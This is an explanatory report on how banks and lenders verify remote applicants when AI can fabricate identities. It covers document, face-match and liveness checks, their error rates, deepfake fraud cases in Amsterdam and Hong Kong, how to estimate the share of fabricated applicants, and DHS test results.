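# Verifying applicants in automated banking and lending when AI can fabricate identities

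## What an automated bank or lender checks, and how an applicant can be fabricated

Remote identity verification is how a bank or lender establishes, without meeting an applicant, that the applicant exists and is the person named on the form. Financial firms do it partly to protect their own money and partly because the law requires it. The legal duty is called "know your customer" (KYC). *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a paper from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, states the core requirement: firms must identify customers from "reliable documents, data or information from independent sources".

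KYC is part of a wider duty, customer due diligence, which continues after the account opens. To identify a new customer, a US bank may ask for an unexpired government document with a photograph. After that, it has to understand what the customer wants the account for, keep a risk profile and watch for suspicious transactions. FinCEN (2024), the financial-crime bureau of the US Treasury, described both duties in an alert about deepfakes, meaning images, videos or voices that AI has made or altered to pass as a real person. It issued the alert after banks began reporting more suspected deepfakes in 2023, often in forged identity documents.

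For remote applicants, software now makes much of the decision. The verifying agent is that software, with or without human staff, and its job is to decide whether to accept an applicant. A fabricated applicant is an application in the name of an invented person, or of a real person who did not apply. (Software agents can now fill in forms for perfectly real people too, but the application below has a human holding the phone, or appears to.)

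### One loan, from first screen to payout

Suppose somebody applies for a $5,000 loan on a phone and no employee takes part. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, call this "remote unattended" identity proofing, and the verifier controls neither the place nor the device. NIST wrote the guidelines for government agencies and identity providers, not as a rule for banks, but a lender's app follows much the same steps. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the typical mobile sequence, in which the app captures an identity document, reads its chip if there is one, and takes a selfie to compare with the document.

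An application form first collects a name, a date of birth, an address and usually a government number. The lender checks whether those details identify exactly one person among everyone it might serve. This doesn't establish that the applicant is that person, since anyone who has seen the details can type them. Under NIST's guidelines, knowing a Social Security number does not count as evidence of identity, and verifiers may not rely on quiz questions about someone's past to establish who is applying.

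The applicant next submits a photograph of a passport, licence or identity card. The software checks that the layout is right for that type of document, the security features are present, nothing looks altered, and the printed data match the barcode or machine-readable strip. Because it works from an image, it assumes that a physical document was in front of the camera. It also assumes that the issuing office gave the document to the right person. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of document forgery, describes failures at issuance as rare but potentially systemic.

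Then the app takes the selfie and compares it with the portrait on the document. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, describe the purpose as ensuring that the person presenting the document is the person pictured on it. The software only measures how closely the two images resemble each other. The comparison serves this purpose only if the portrait is the one the issuer printed and the selfie came from a real face.

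The liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera at that moment, either by analysing the images already captured or by asking the applicant to do something, such as blink or move their head. This assumes that the images came from the phone's camera.

The verifying agent looks up the applicant's details in the issuer's records or in a source that traces back to them. NIST requires a check against death records. It also recommends checking whether the phone number has recently moved to another user or device, how long the phone or email account has existed, and whether the same device keeps appearing in other applications. Records can show that an identity exists and that its details agree, but not who is holding the phone. Checking them also relies on each record belonging to a real person, which fails once an invented person has acquired a credit file. The device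 checks depend on fraud looking different from ordinary use.

Last, a credit model estimates whether the applicant will repay, using income, debts, past borrowing and similar information. The model assumes that this history belongs to the applicant. If it belongs to somebody else, a good history increases the amount the lender will offer to the wrong person. NIST's guidelines don't cover decisions about who qualifies for a service, but they do require the verifier to send a notice, to an address or phone number it has validated, with instructions for disputing the identity check. That notice may be a person's first sign that someone else has used their name.

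### Why a face match is only a comparison of pictures

*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) writes the selfie and liveness steps as mathematical functions. Face verification, FV(x₁, x₂), takes only two images and returns "Verified" or "NotVerified". A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far apart the two lists are. Liveness detection, LD(V), takes only a sequence of video frames and returns "Detected" or "NotDetected". The applicant passes if FV returns "Verified" and LD returns "Detected".

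FV receives only two images, and LD receives only a longer sequence of images. Neither receives any information about whether the name on the card belongs to the face on it. Amada and colleagues assume that the registered image, here the document photo, is genuine. Even if it is, a deepfake that resembles the photo and moves convincingly can pass both checks while the real owner of the face is elsewhere.

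A simpler failure occurs when the card is forged and carries the applicant's own photograph. The face match is correct and a living man is in front of the camera, but he isn't the person named on the card.

NIST warns that comparing a captured face with a reference image does not stop injected or forged media. It judges that liveness checks and live capture of the document make these attacks harder but do not cover every case. The face match is still useful because it ties a face to a document, but other checks must establish that the person is present and the document is genuine.

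### Invented people, impersonated people and hybrids

A synthetic identity is an invented person, made from false details that are often mixed with real ones. The Federal Reserve's *Toolkit Module 1* divides synthetic identity fraud into two parts, creating the identity and then using it. In impersonation, the applicant poses as a real person, using that person's name, identification number and history.

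FATF reports that one jurisdiction has seen "hybrid" identities, which combine victims' details with the suspects' own. These are not clearly distinct from synthetic identities, which can also contain a real person's number. A workable test is whether a real person would recognise the application as being in their name.

The type of fabrication affects which check should catch it. An invented person should fail a check against the issuer's records, since no issuer has an entry for them, but may pass the face match. An impersonator's details match the records, so the application should fail at the face match. A hybrid can combine a victim's records with a suspect's face, so each check on its own may confirm something true.

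Who is harmed also depends on the type of fraud. When an invented borrower disappears, the lender takes the loss. There is nobody to pursue and no victim to complain, so the lender may record the loan as an ordinary bad debt and never learn that it was fraud. Impersonation hurts the real person, who finds a debt and a damaged credit record and has to argue that the loan was never theirs. If the argument succeeds, the lender may lose money as well. A hybrid can harm both the lender and the person whose details were used.

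An account opened with a fabricated identity, unlike a loan, can harm people who have never dealt with the bank. FinCEN found from banks' reports that criminals had opened accounts using identities they had probably produced with generative AI, then used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including online scams, check fraud and unemployment fraud. The bank itself may lose nothing, so its reason to catch these applicants comes mainly from its KYC duty rather than from its own credit losses.

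### Presentation and injection attacks

Attacks differ in whose identity the applicant claims and in how the false evidence reaches the verifying agent. Das and colleagues sort attacks on document checks by where the forged content enters, and the same division works for face checks.

In a presentation attack, the applicant puts something fake in front of the camera, such as a photo, a screen or a mask. The camera works normally and sends an accurate image of it.

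In an injection attack, the attacker sends the verifying agent prepared or generated video in place of the picture from the applicant's camera.

A liveness check that is good at spotting masks and screens may give only partial protection against injected video. NIST asks for separate controls to raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the footage.

### The two errors and their many names

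A check's false acceptance rate is the share of fabricated applicants or attacks it lets through, and its false refusal rate is the share of genuine applicants it rejects. Test reports rarely use these names consistently. For face matching, they usually give a false accept rate (FAR) and a false reject rate (FRR).

Researchers use two error rates to measure liveness checks, and document checks too. Busch (2024), in *ISO/IEC 30107*, gives the standard's wording for both. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the proportion of attacks of one type that the check classes as genuine, so it is a false acceptance rate. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the proportion of genuine presentations that the check classes as attacks, so it is a false refusal rate. In the standard itself, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack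 detection* (2023), a "false positive" is a genuine user whom the check flags as an attacker, so a reader who takes "positive" to mean "accepted" will read every result backwards.

| Check | False acceptance | False refusal | Limits in NIST's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | FAR, or false match rate | FRR, or false non-match rate | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Document check | APCER, or document false acceptance rate | BPCER, or document false rejection rate | 10% and 10% |
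| Liveness check | APCER | BPCER | Under 7% of impostor attacks accepted; no limit given for refusals |

The document limits are loose enough that a checker could reject one in ten genuine documents, pass one in ten forgeries, and still comply.

The face-match limit covers an easier case, though it looks far stricter. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 normally describes how often a random stranger's face happens to match, not how often an attacker succeeds with a picture of the right face. ISO/IEC points out that many biometric tests use cooperative subjects, while attackers look for any weakness they can find.

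APCER, the share of attacks accepted as genuine, is calculated separately for each type of attack because an overall average can hide a type that always succeeds. In an example from ISO/IEC, two systems each face ten types of attack. The first detects 90% of all attempts, but it catches nine types every time and misses the tenth every time. Its APCER for the tenth type is therefore 100%, and an attacker who discovers that type can always get in. The second system detects 85% of all attempts and has an APCER of 15% for every type, which makes it the better system for most security purposes. Das and colleagues report that even the strongest public models had an APCER above 25% on previously unseen synthetic ID cards.

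Both error rates depend on the score above which the software treats something as suspicious. Lowering that threshold lets fewer attacks through but fails more genuine people. In the test by Howard and colleagues, vendors set their liveness systems to aim for a BPCER of 1%, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a refusal. Papers on deepfake detection, including the one by Amada and colleagues, often report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not show either error rate at the threshold a bank uses.

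### Evidence that the other side may have made

The verifying agent works from typed text, an image of a card, a short video, a few facts about a device and any available records, and never observes the applicant directly. Apart from the records, nearly all of this comes from the applicant's side. A dishonest applicant can therefore send whatever will pass the checks, and can learn from each refusal.

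For this reason NIST requires verifiers to keep unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details matched the records, and advises against telling them exactly why they failed. As a result, an honest applicant who fails because of an old address on file may not find out that the address was the problem.

In the worst case, the files of a genuine applicant and a fabricated one look the same in every respect the software measures, so examining them more closely will not tell them apart. Evidence from outside the applicant's control might, which is presumably why the rule FATF quotes includes the words "independent sources". Without such evidence, the verifying agent can only judge by how common fabricated applicants are among similar files.

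## Estimating how many fabricated applicants apply and get through

To judge a doubtful application, a bank or lender needs a starting estimate of how common fabricated applicants are. At first, it has to build that estimate from cases and counts reported by others.

The share of applications that are fabricated, written *p* below, depends on how many criminals apply. The share of opened accounts that are fabricated also depends on the bank's checks. A bank with very few fabricated accounts may therefore have excellent checks and a high *p*, or terrible checks and no criminals applying. Much of the public evidence covers only accounts that criminals managed to open, so estimating *p* from it requires some assumptions.

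Court judgments deserve the most weight because the defendant had a reason to contest the facts. Police statements deserve slightly less because they describe allegations. Official assessments draw on many countries but often repeat other people's numbers. Journalists can check a story but don't have the bank's files. Companies that sell identity checks do have them, but they also have a reason to make the threat look large.

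### The Amsterdam case

The best-documented case is from ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank whose app asks new customers for a photo identity document and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* describes a hearing in March 2026. A man had submitted other people's identity documents with altered images of his own face, and the bank had opened 46 accounts in their names. He had tricked some of the documents' owners into sending him copies.

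The scheme came to light through a crude mistake in one application, which paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man. ABN AMRO investigated and found the rest.

The man told the court that he knew nothing about any deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated videos, and that someone else had produced the images by remotely controlling his computer. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. Prosecutors asked for 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and €6,240 in compensation for the bank.

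The court was expected to rule on 31 March but ruled on 17 June. Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a summary of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS, confirms that the court convicted him and imposed the sentence prosecutors had requested. It puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than at the hearing, and says he opened them in 2025. The court also ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026).

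That compensation comes to less than €300 an account, which understates the harm because other people lost money to criminals who used the accounts. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that he kept opening accounts for months, and that criminals used them for scams in which a caller poses as a bank's helpdesk, among other things.

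Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that police arrested a second man on 28 October and that a court has extended his detention by thirty days. The regional broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, so this is very probably the same fraud. The bank went to the police in May 2025, more than a year before the first conviction, so court records describe attacks from a year or two earlier.

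The Amsterdam case provides little information for estimating *p* beyond the 47 accepted applications. Nobody has reported how many of the man's applications the bank refused, or how many honest people applied in the same months. The case also came to light only because he submitted a face whose sex didn't match the document. Someone who avoided that mistake might still be opening accounts and would not appear in any court record.

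### The Hong Kong arrests

Hong Kong police have published a count of attempts, which the Dutch reports lack. South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025) covers the arrest of eight people in April 2025. Police accuse them of using at least 21 identity cards, which their owners had all reported lost, to apply for bank accounts 44 times. Thirty of the applications (68%) succeeded.

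In half of its successful applications, the group had used AI to alter the photograph on the card. In the rest it had replaced the photograph with a different one, which is the plain forgery described earlier and doesn't need a deepfake. A bank that counts only deepfakes would therefore have missed about half of this group's successes.

These accounts were worth more to the criminals than the Amsterdam accounts apparently cost the bank. Police said the group used these accounts to borrow money and make card purchases totalling HK$860,000 (about US$110,000), and to launder more than HK$1.2 million.

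Two other Hong Kong cases have usable numbers. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports on a group that police broke up in 2023. The group used at least eight stolen identity cards to open 54 bank accounts, and sent up to 90 loan applications to 20 banks and finance companies. It obtained only four loans, worth HK$200,000 in total. At least 20 of the loan applications used face-swapping, according to the South China Morning Post.

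In October 2025 police arrested another 22 people. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reports that 19 of the group's 23 applications succeeded, across seven banks and payment firms. The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that police suspect the group of laundering more than HK$190 million.

| Case | Known attempts | Known successes | Success rate | Legal status when reported |
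|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, accounts opened in 2025 | Not reported | 47 accounts | Unknown | One conviction, second suspect held |
| Hong Kong, 2023, loans | Up to 90 | 4 loans | About 4% | Six arrests |
| Hong Kong, April 2025, accounts | 44 | 30 accounts | 68% | Eight arrests |
| Hong Kong, October 2025, accounts | 23 | 19 accounts | 83% | 22 arrests |

The last two rows may include some of the same applications, so pooling them to estimate that about three in four fabricated applicants get through could count some applications twice. The October group was active from September 2024 to April 2025, so it overlapped with the group that police arrested that April, and both used altered cards that their owners had reported lost.

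Even on its own, the 68% isn't a false acceptance rate for Hong Kong's banks, because the 44 applications are far from a random sample of attacks. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 53% to 80%. But one group made all of them, using 21 cards, so a weakness at one bank could explain several of the successes. Police also tend to find groups through the accounts those groups have opened, so a group that fails everywhere is harder to find. Both facts make 68% more likely to be too high than too low as an average over all attackers.

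The 4% for loans looks much better for the lenders, but identity checks may not be the reason. A lender can also turn down a fabricated applicant over income, debts or past borrowing, as it would a real one, and the same group did open 54 bank accounts.

### From solved cases to a lower bound

All of these cases involved real people's documents, as one would expect, because only a real person can complain. Police cases are therefore evidence about impersonation, but they are almost no help in estimating how many applicants are wholly invented.

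The identity-card group arrested in April 2025 was a small part of a citywide operation in which Hong Kong police arrested 503 people over 404 cases, mostly employment frauds, investment swindles and online shopping scams. The HKMA, Hong Kong's banking regulator, has cited a total of 44,480 deception cases, but that figure covers fraud in general, so a bank can't use it to estimate the number of fabricated applicants.

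A bank that treats every account criminals have used as a fabricated applicant will overestimate *p*. In the same operation, police described a ring that arranged for visitors from mainland China to open accounts with false bank, employment and electricity documents. Those visitors were real people who applied for themselves. Police also warned residents against renting, lending or selling access to their accounts. Such an account can carry stolen money even if its owner passed every identity check honestly.

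An absence of local cases is weak evidence about the risk. In May 2024 the Dutch finance minister told the lower house of parliament that a face-recognition attack then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The minister was speaking only about that incident, and the next year the man in Amsterdam opened his 47 accounts.

### What FATF and INTERPOL add

FATF's December 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes has authority because FATF sets the rules, and it is useful evidence that the problem exists in more than one country. But it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs. The paper is based on a June 2025 roundtable and discussions among experts, and FATF (2025) promised "a few case studies" when it announced the paper after its October meeting. Countries put such cases forward because they are instructive, and nobody can calculate a rate from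 them without knowing how many ordinary applications there were as well.

FATF also warned in October that criminals can produce deepfakes at scale, which is a fair statement about what is possible. Isle of Man GSC's *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026), a notice from the island's gambling regulator, says FATF's paper is meant to raise awareness, and that seems the right way to read it.

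INTERPOL, the international police organisation, published its global assessment of financial fraud in March 2026. Two numbers from it are widely quoted, but neither helps to estimate *p*.

INTERPOL (2026) lists among its key findings that "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The announcement gives no source for the figure and doesn't define "profitable", which could mean takings per operation, takings per victim, or return on money spent. These can differ enormously. It is also unclear what the comparison holds constant. If large, well-run criminal groups earn 4.5 times as much as small ones and were also the first to adopt AI, the ratio would be 4.5 even if AI had added nothing to anyone's income. Until someone publishes the data, it is safest to leave the figure out of any calculation.

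The $442 billion figure is easier to trace. In its closing statement on the fraud summit it held that month with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, INTERPOL attributes it to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, as an estimate of worldwide losses from organised fraud and scams. INTERPOL's own report, quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, warns that under-reporting makes the cost of fraud hard to estimate and introduces the number as what "one estimate suggests". ThePrint's *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026), a news agency story, opens without that caution, reporting that INTERPOL said the sum had been "siphoned off from the global economy".

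The alliance's estimate covers every kind of scam, including those in which a real bank customer sends money to a criminal. Even if it is exactly right, no bank could use it to work out how many of its own applicants are fabricated.

INTERPOL's fraud-related notices and alerts to member countries have risen by 54% since 2024, and it has supported more than 1,500 transnational fraud cases. These are counts of police activity, so the rise probably reflects both more fraud and more police attention to it.

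### Sellers' counts and vendors' detections

In April 2026 MIT Technology Review published a count of sellers who offer ways around identity checks. Such a count shows that attackers don't need to be skilled, because they can buy a method from someone else. It doesn't show how many applications result, since one seller may have a thousand customers and another none, and some may be swindling their customers.

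Vendors of identity checks publish far more numbers than anyone else. Entrust, for example, has reported a 165% rise in deepfake detections. A reader might conclude that attacks have grown by 165%, but the number of detections is a product of several things:

detections = applications examined × share that are deepfakes × share of deepfakes caught

Suppose a vendor's customers send it 50% more applications than the year before, and an update raises the share of deepfakes it catches from 40% to 60%. Detections then rise by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, even if the share of applications that are deepfakes stays the same. A 165% rise in detections is a factor of 2.65, so in this invented example that share has gone up by only 18%. With other assumptions, the same 165% rise could reflect a much larger increase in the share. The vendor could resolve the uncertainty by publishing all the figures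 used in this calculation.

A vendor's detection figures also can't include the deepfakes it missed, which are the ones that cost its customers money. Its customers aren't a random sample of banks either, because a firm that has just suffered an attack has more reason to buy protection.

A percentage increase also doesn't show how low the starting count was. AMLP Forum, a site about money-laundering rules, reports that AI-linked fraud recorded by the City of London Police rose 395% in 2025/26, from 193 cases to 956. That total is still small, covers AI-linked fraud of all kinds, and includes only cases where somebody noticed that AI was involved.

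Vendors also repeat other people's evidence. iProov (2026), which sells face verification, published an account of the Amsterdam case on 24 April, nearly two months before the court convicted the man. It stated as fact that he had opened the accounts. The court later agreed, so the early claim did not distort readers' estimates. But a bank that reads about the same 47 accounts in a news report, a vendor's blog and an industry newsletter has still learned of only one case.

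### False alarms in a bank's own figures

A bank's own detections are better evidence than a vendor's, provided the bank corrects them for false alarms. Let *f* be the share of all applications that a check flags, *a* its false acceptance rate and *r* its false refusal rate. The flags come from fabricated applicants whom the check catches and genuine applicants whom it wrongly rejects:

*f* = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

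Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* − *r*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

If a check flags 1.9% of applications, misses 10% of fabricated ones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, then the fabricated share of applications is *p* = 0.009 / 0.89, or about 1%. Roughly half of the flagged applicants are genuine.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. If the check rejects 1.8% of genuine applicants, the same 1.9% flag rate implies that *p* is about 0.11%, nine times lower. The vendors in the government test by Howard and colleagues aimed for a 1% false refusal rate in their liveness checks, so a bank could see about one flag per hundred applicants with no attacks. If a report that "1% of applicants are deepfakes" is based on raw flags from such a check, those flags might all be genuine applicants rejected for reasons such as a blurry camera.

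### Invented borrowers hidden among bad debts

Estimates of what synthetic identities cost lenders are based on even weaker evidence, because lenders often record these losses as ordinary bad debts. To estimate the loss from fraud, an analyst has to decide afterwards which defaulters never existed.

If a lender writes off $40 million a year and an analyst assumes that synthetic identities account for 5% of it, the estimated loss is $2 million. If the analyst assumes 20%, the estimate is $8 million. The write-off total comes from audited accounts, which can make either estimate look more reliable than it is, but the difference between them comes entirely from the assumed percentage.

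Analysts can try to base the percentage on signs of invention, such as a short credit history. But real people can have short histories too, particularly the young and recent immigrants, and some of them default. Counting them as synthetic makes the estimate too high. An invented borrower who built up a convincing record before disappearing may show none of these signs, so the estimate can also be too low. Without checking the issuer's records, analysts can't tell which error is larger.

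Dollar losses are also hard to convert into numbers of people. A loss of $8 million is 1,600 borrowers if each took $5,000, or 400 if each took $20,000. Either count includes only borrowers the lender accepted. Estimating *p* from an industry-wide loss figure requires assuming a share of defaults, a loss per borrower and an acceptance rate, so the result depends mostly on those assumptions.

### Defending 0.1%, 1% or 5%

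The evidence leaves a wide range of possible estimates. The table applies three starting estimates to a lender that receives 100,000 remote applications a year, first assuming that its checks miss 10% of fabricated applicants, then assuming that they perform as badly as the Hong Kong banks' checks did against the group arrested in April 2025.

| Starting estimate of *p* | Fabricated applicants | Accepted if checks miss 10% | Accepted if checks miss 68% |
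|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 68 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 680 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 500 | 3,400 |

For a large bank with a steady flow of ordinary customers, a reasonable estimate is that 0.1% of applications are fabricated. Suppose the bank receives 200,000 remote applications a year and one group has opened 47 accounts, as in the Amsterdam case. At the Hong Kong success rate, that would take about 69 attempts, or 0.035% of applications. Two more groups of the same size, if they went unnoticed, would bring the total to roughly 0.1%. The number of unnoticed groups is a guess, but it would take about thirty groups in all to reach 1%.

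A lender could justify an estimate of 1% from its own flags, as in the calculation above, if it has measured its false refusal rate on its own customers. An estimate of 1% is a more natural starting point for an online lender that pays out within minutes, because it offers criminals quick money. Such lenders probably attract more fabricated applicants, though the public cases don't prove it.

A yearly average of 5% for a large bank is hard to support from police or court evidence, but a temporary rate of 5% for a small lender is quite believable because fabricated applications arrive in batches. The Hong Kong group of 2023 spread up to 90 loan applications over 20 firms. If a group sent 90 applications to a single lender in a month when 1,800 genuine people applied, 4.8% of that month's applicants would be fabricated. The lender's average for the year might still be well under 1%.

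Records of early default can rule out some combinations. Suppose that 1% of a lender's new borrowers never make a payment, and that its credit model approves genuine and fabricated applicants at the same rate once they pass the identity checks. If fabricated borrowers never pay anything, they can make up at most 1% of new borrowers. With a 1% false refusal rate and checks that miss 68% of fabricated applicants, *p* can then be at most about 1.4%. If the checks miss only 10%, *p* could be as high as about 9%, because the checks would stop most fabricated applicants before they got a loan. The limit doesn't hold if fabricated borrowers repay for a while to qualify for more credit, so it applies better to one-off loans than to credit cards.

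A large bank with no data of its own could reasonably start by assuming that about 0.1% of its applicants are fabricated, and a fast online lender about 1%. Either should raise its estimate sharply when linked applications begin to arrive. These starting figures are judgements based on little evidence, so both should be ready to revise them substantially.

### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful thing a bank could do is audit a random sample of applications, including ones that raised no suspicion, using evidence much stronger than its normal checks. If an audit of *n* applications finds no fabricated ones, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*. That limit would be 5% for 60 applications, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000. Auditing 3,000 would be expensive but not unreasonable for a large bank.

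The bank has to draw its sample from everyone who applied. If it audits only the customers it accepted, it learns how many fabricated applicants got through, but it still needs its false acceptance rate to work back to *p*. Laboratory tests can provide a first value for that rate, although the attacks they use may not resemble the ones the bank faces. The bank should also record which applications seem to come from the same group. In Amsterdam, one man's face was behind all 47 accounts, so those accounts are closer to one observation than to 47.

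Some applicants won't cooperate with an audit, and the bank can't drop them from the sample, because people using fabricated identities have the most reason not to reply. If 294 out of 300 applicants prove genuine and six never answer, the fabricated share of the sample could be anywhere from zero to 2%. The bank would learn more from following up with those six than from auditing another hundred people who cooperate.

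## Measuring how well document, face and liveness checks work

To measure a check's false acceptance rate, testers have to attack it deliberately and record which attempts were attacks, because the fabricated applicants a bank misses look like its ordinary customers. To measure the false refusal rate, they need a large number of people whose identities are not in doubt.

### What a good test involves

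Vendors regularly run such tests, but each chooses its own attacks, volunteers and threshold, so two vendors' figures rarely measure the same thing. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) gives this as one reason for independent testing. The argument is sound, although SAIC is hardly neutral, since it is a contractor that sells testing and its staff work on the US government tests described below.

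The tester also needs faces and attacks that weren't used to train the software. Researchers have published many collections of photos, screens and masks for testing, but Howard and colleagues point out that developers can train on them. The software then scores better on those collections than it would on real applicants. A tester can avoid this by collecting new images or keeping its own collection secret.

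Testing on new images still overstates how well the software works if staff took the images carefully, because real applicants take their own selfies on whatever phone they own, sometimes in dark rooms.

In September 2024, Howard and colleagues had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on three ordinary phones, then ran the pictures through nine commercial liveness systems. All nine were passive, meaning they judge the selfie alone, whereas active systems ask the applicant to do something. With office lighting and a member of staff guiding the volunteer, seven of the nine rejected fewer than 3% of genuine people on every phone. That number fell to four when volunteers had only an app's instructions to follow, and to one in near darkness.

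One system refused almost nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Galaxy S22. A bank that tested it only on well-lit pictures would have missed the low-light refusals.

On average the effects were smaller. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical system that refuses 1.4% of genuine people in good conditions would refuse 2.8% when they take the selfie unaided and 5.4% in low light.

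These figures measure only how often genuine users were refused. The experiment included no attacks, so a check that accepted everybody would have scored perfectly, and the one system that did well everywhere may have been either accurate or lenient. A useful test therefore reports how often a system refuses genuine users and how often it accepts attacks, both measured at the same threshold. Howard and colleagues warn that a firm with a fragile system may loosen it so that fewer genuine users fail, and will then catch fewer attacks even in good light.

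The number of people tested also limits how precisely a refusal rate can be measured. About half of the volunteers, a little over 300, took part in the guided sessions. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to an audit, a system that refused none of them could still refuse up to about 1% of genuine people in the long run.

### Matching selfies to documents

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran in three phases at the Maryland Test Facility. DHS set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure. It published the results without naming the vendors, but several have since said which system was theirs.

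Phase 1 tested whether software could match a selfie to the portrait on an identity document. It used 1,632 volunteers and the same three phone models as the experiment by Howard and colleagues, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Of the 16 systems, 10 met all the thresholds and 5 met all the goals, the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

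The best face matching systems make few errors. Paravision, which sells face recognition, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons, or about one in 300,000. It also reported rejecting fewer than 0.08% of genuine people.

The 8 million figure presumably comes from comparing each volunteer's selfie with every other volunteer's document on three phones, which gives 7.99 million pairs. Most of these "impostors" would therefore have looked nothing like the person on the card. For example, telling a 25-year-old woman apart from a 60-year-old man would count as one successful rejection.

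DHS therefore also looked at pairs of demographically similar people. For the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common among these pairs, and only 7 of the 16 systems had acceptable rates. Paravision's system was the only one with a rate below one in 10,000. Shufti, another vendor that met all the main goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000. That is double the rate NIST allows for ordinary matching, though Shufti described it as strong resistance to impostors.

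The three worst systems refused more than half of the genuine volunteers. Taking the selfie caused no difficulty, but Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at SAIC who worked on the test, said that some systems had trouble as early as cropping the portrait from the photo of the document.

The look-alike comparisons used other people's ordinary selfies, not masks or face swaps, although Biometric Update called them "spoof attacks". Phase 1 therefore provides little evidence about deepfakes, and a more accurate matcher won't necessarily be better at rejecting a generated video that closely resembles the portrait on the card.

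### Telling genuine documents from forged ones

Phase 2 tested seven document checkers on genuine American documents and on forgeries that DHS obtained with the help of its investigators' forensic laboratory. The results were much worse than those for faces. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one, system 6, met the threshold on both measures.

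System 4 refused more than 97% of genuine documents but accepted more than 10% of forgeries. A forgery was therefore over three times as likely as a real licence to be accepted. A bank would have done better without the system, because it was worse than chance at telling the two apart.

System 5, by contrast, refused only 0.6% of genuine documents, the lowest rate in the test, but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. A lender that judged its checks by customer complaints would probably choose System 5. Both systems exceeded even NIST's loose limit of 10% for accepted forgeries.

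Microblink (2026), a vendor that claimed success in this phase, describes nearly half of the systems as no better than chance. That would mean they refused about the same share of genuine documents as of forged ones, so their decisions would not have helped a bank tell the two apart. Microblink also says the test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, while Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. The difference matters to a bank in Texas, for example, because a system that can check one state's licences may not be able to check another's. It matters less to a bank in Europe, since neither account includes European documents.

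DHS did not release detailed results for the twelve systems that took part in an earlier round of the same programme, so nobody outside DHS can easily tell whether document checks are improving.

### Liveness checks against photos, screens and masks

Phase 3 tested 6 active and 12 passive liveness systems. DHS described the attackers it had in mind as people using "high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks, and other techniques", according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. ("PAD" is presentation attack detection, the technical name for this kind of check.)

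Vendors report their results for three classes of attack. According to Facephi, which took part in the 2024 round, class A then covered printed photos and pictures on a screen, class B covered paper masks and video played on a screen, and class C covered more sophisticated attacks that require special equipment and a lot of money.

Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives figures for the three strongest systems:

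| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine people refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive 9 | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | Met every threshold |
| Active 5 | 3.3% | 4.8% | Met every threshold |
| Active 2 | 0% | 6% | Missed the 5% limit on refusals |

Each of the other 15 systems missed at least one threshold. Eight of the 12 passive systems refused few enough genuine people to meet the threshold, but only passive 9 met the threshold for attacks. This is consistent with vendors mostly setting their software to avoid annoying honest customers.

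Banks have no good reason to prefer active checks as a class, at least against photos, screens and masks. Active checks are thought to be safer because they ask the applicant to do something. In this test, the best active system did stop more attacks than the best passive one, but it refused at least twelve times as many genuine people. Active 5 made both kinds of error more often than passive 9 and took 23 seconds, compared with 2.3.

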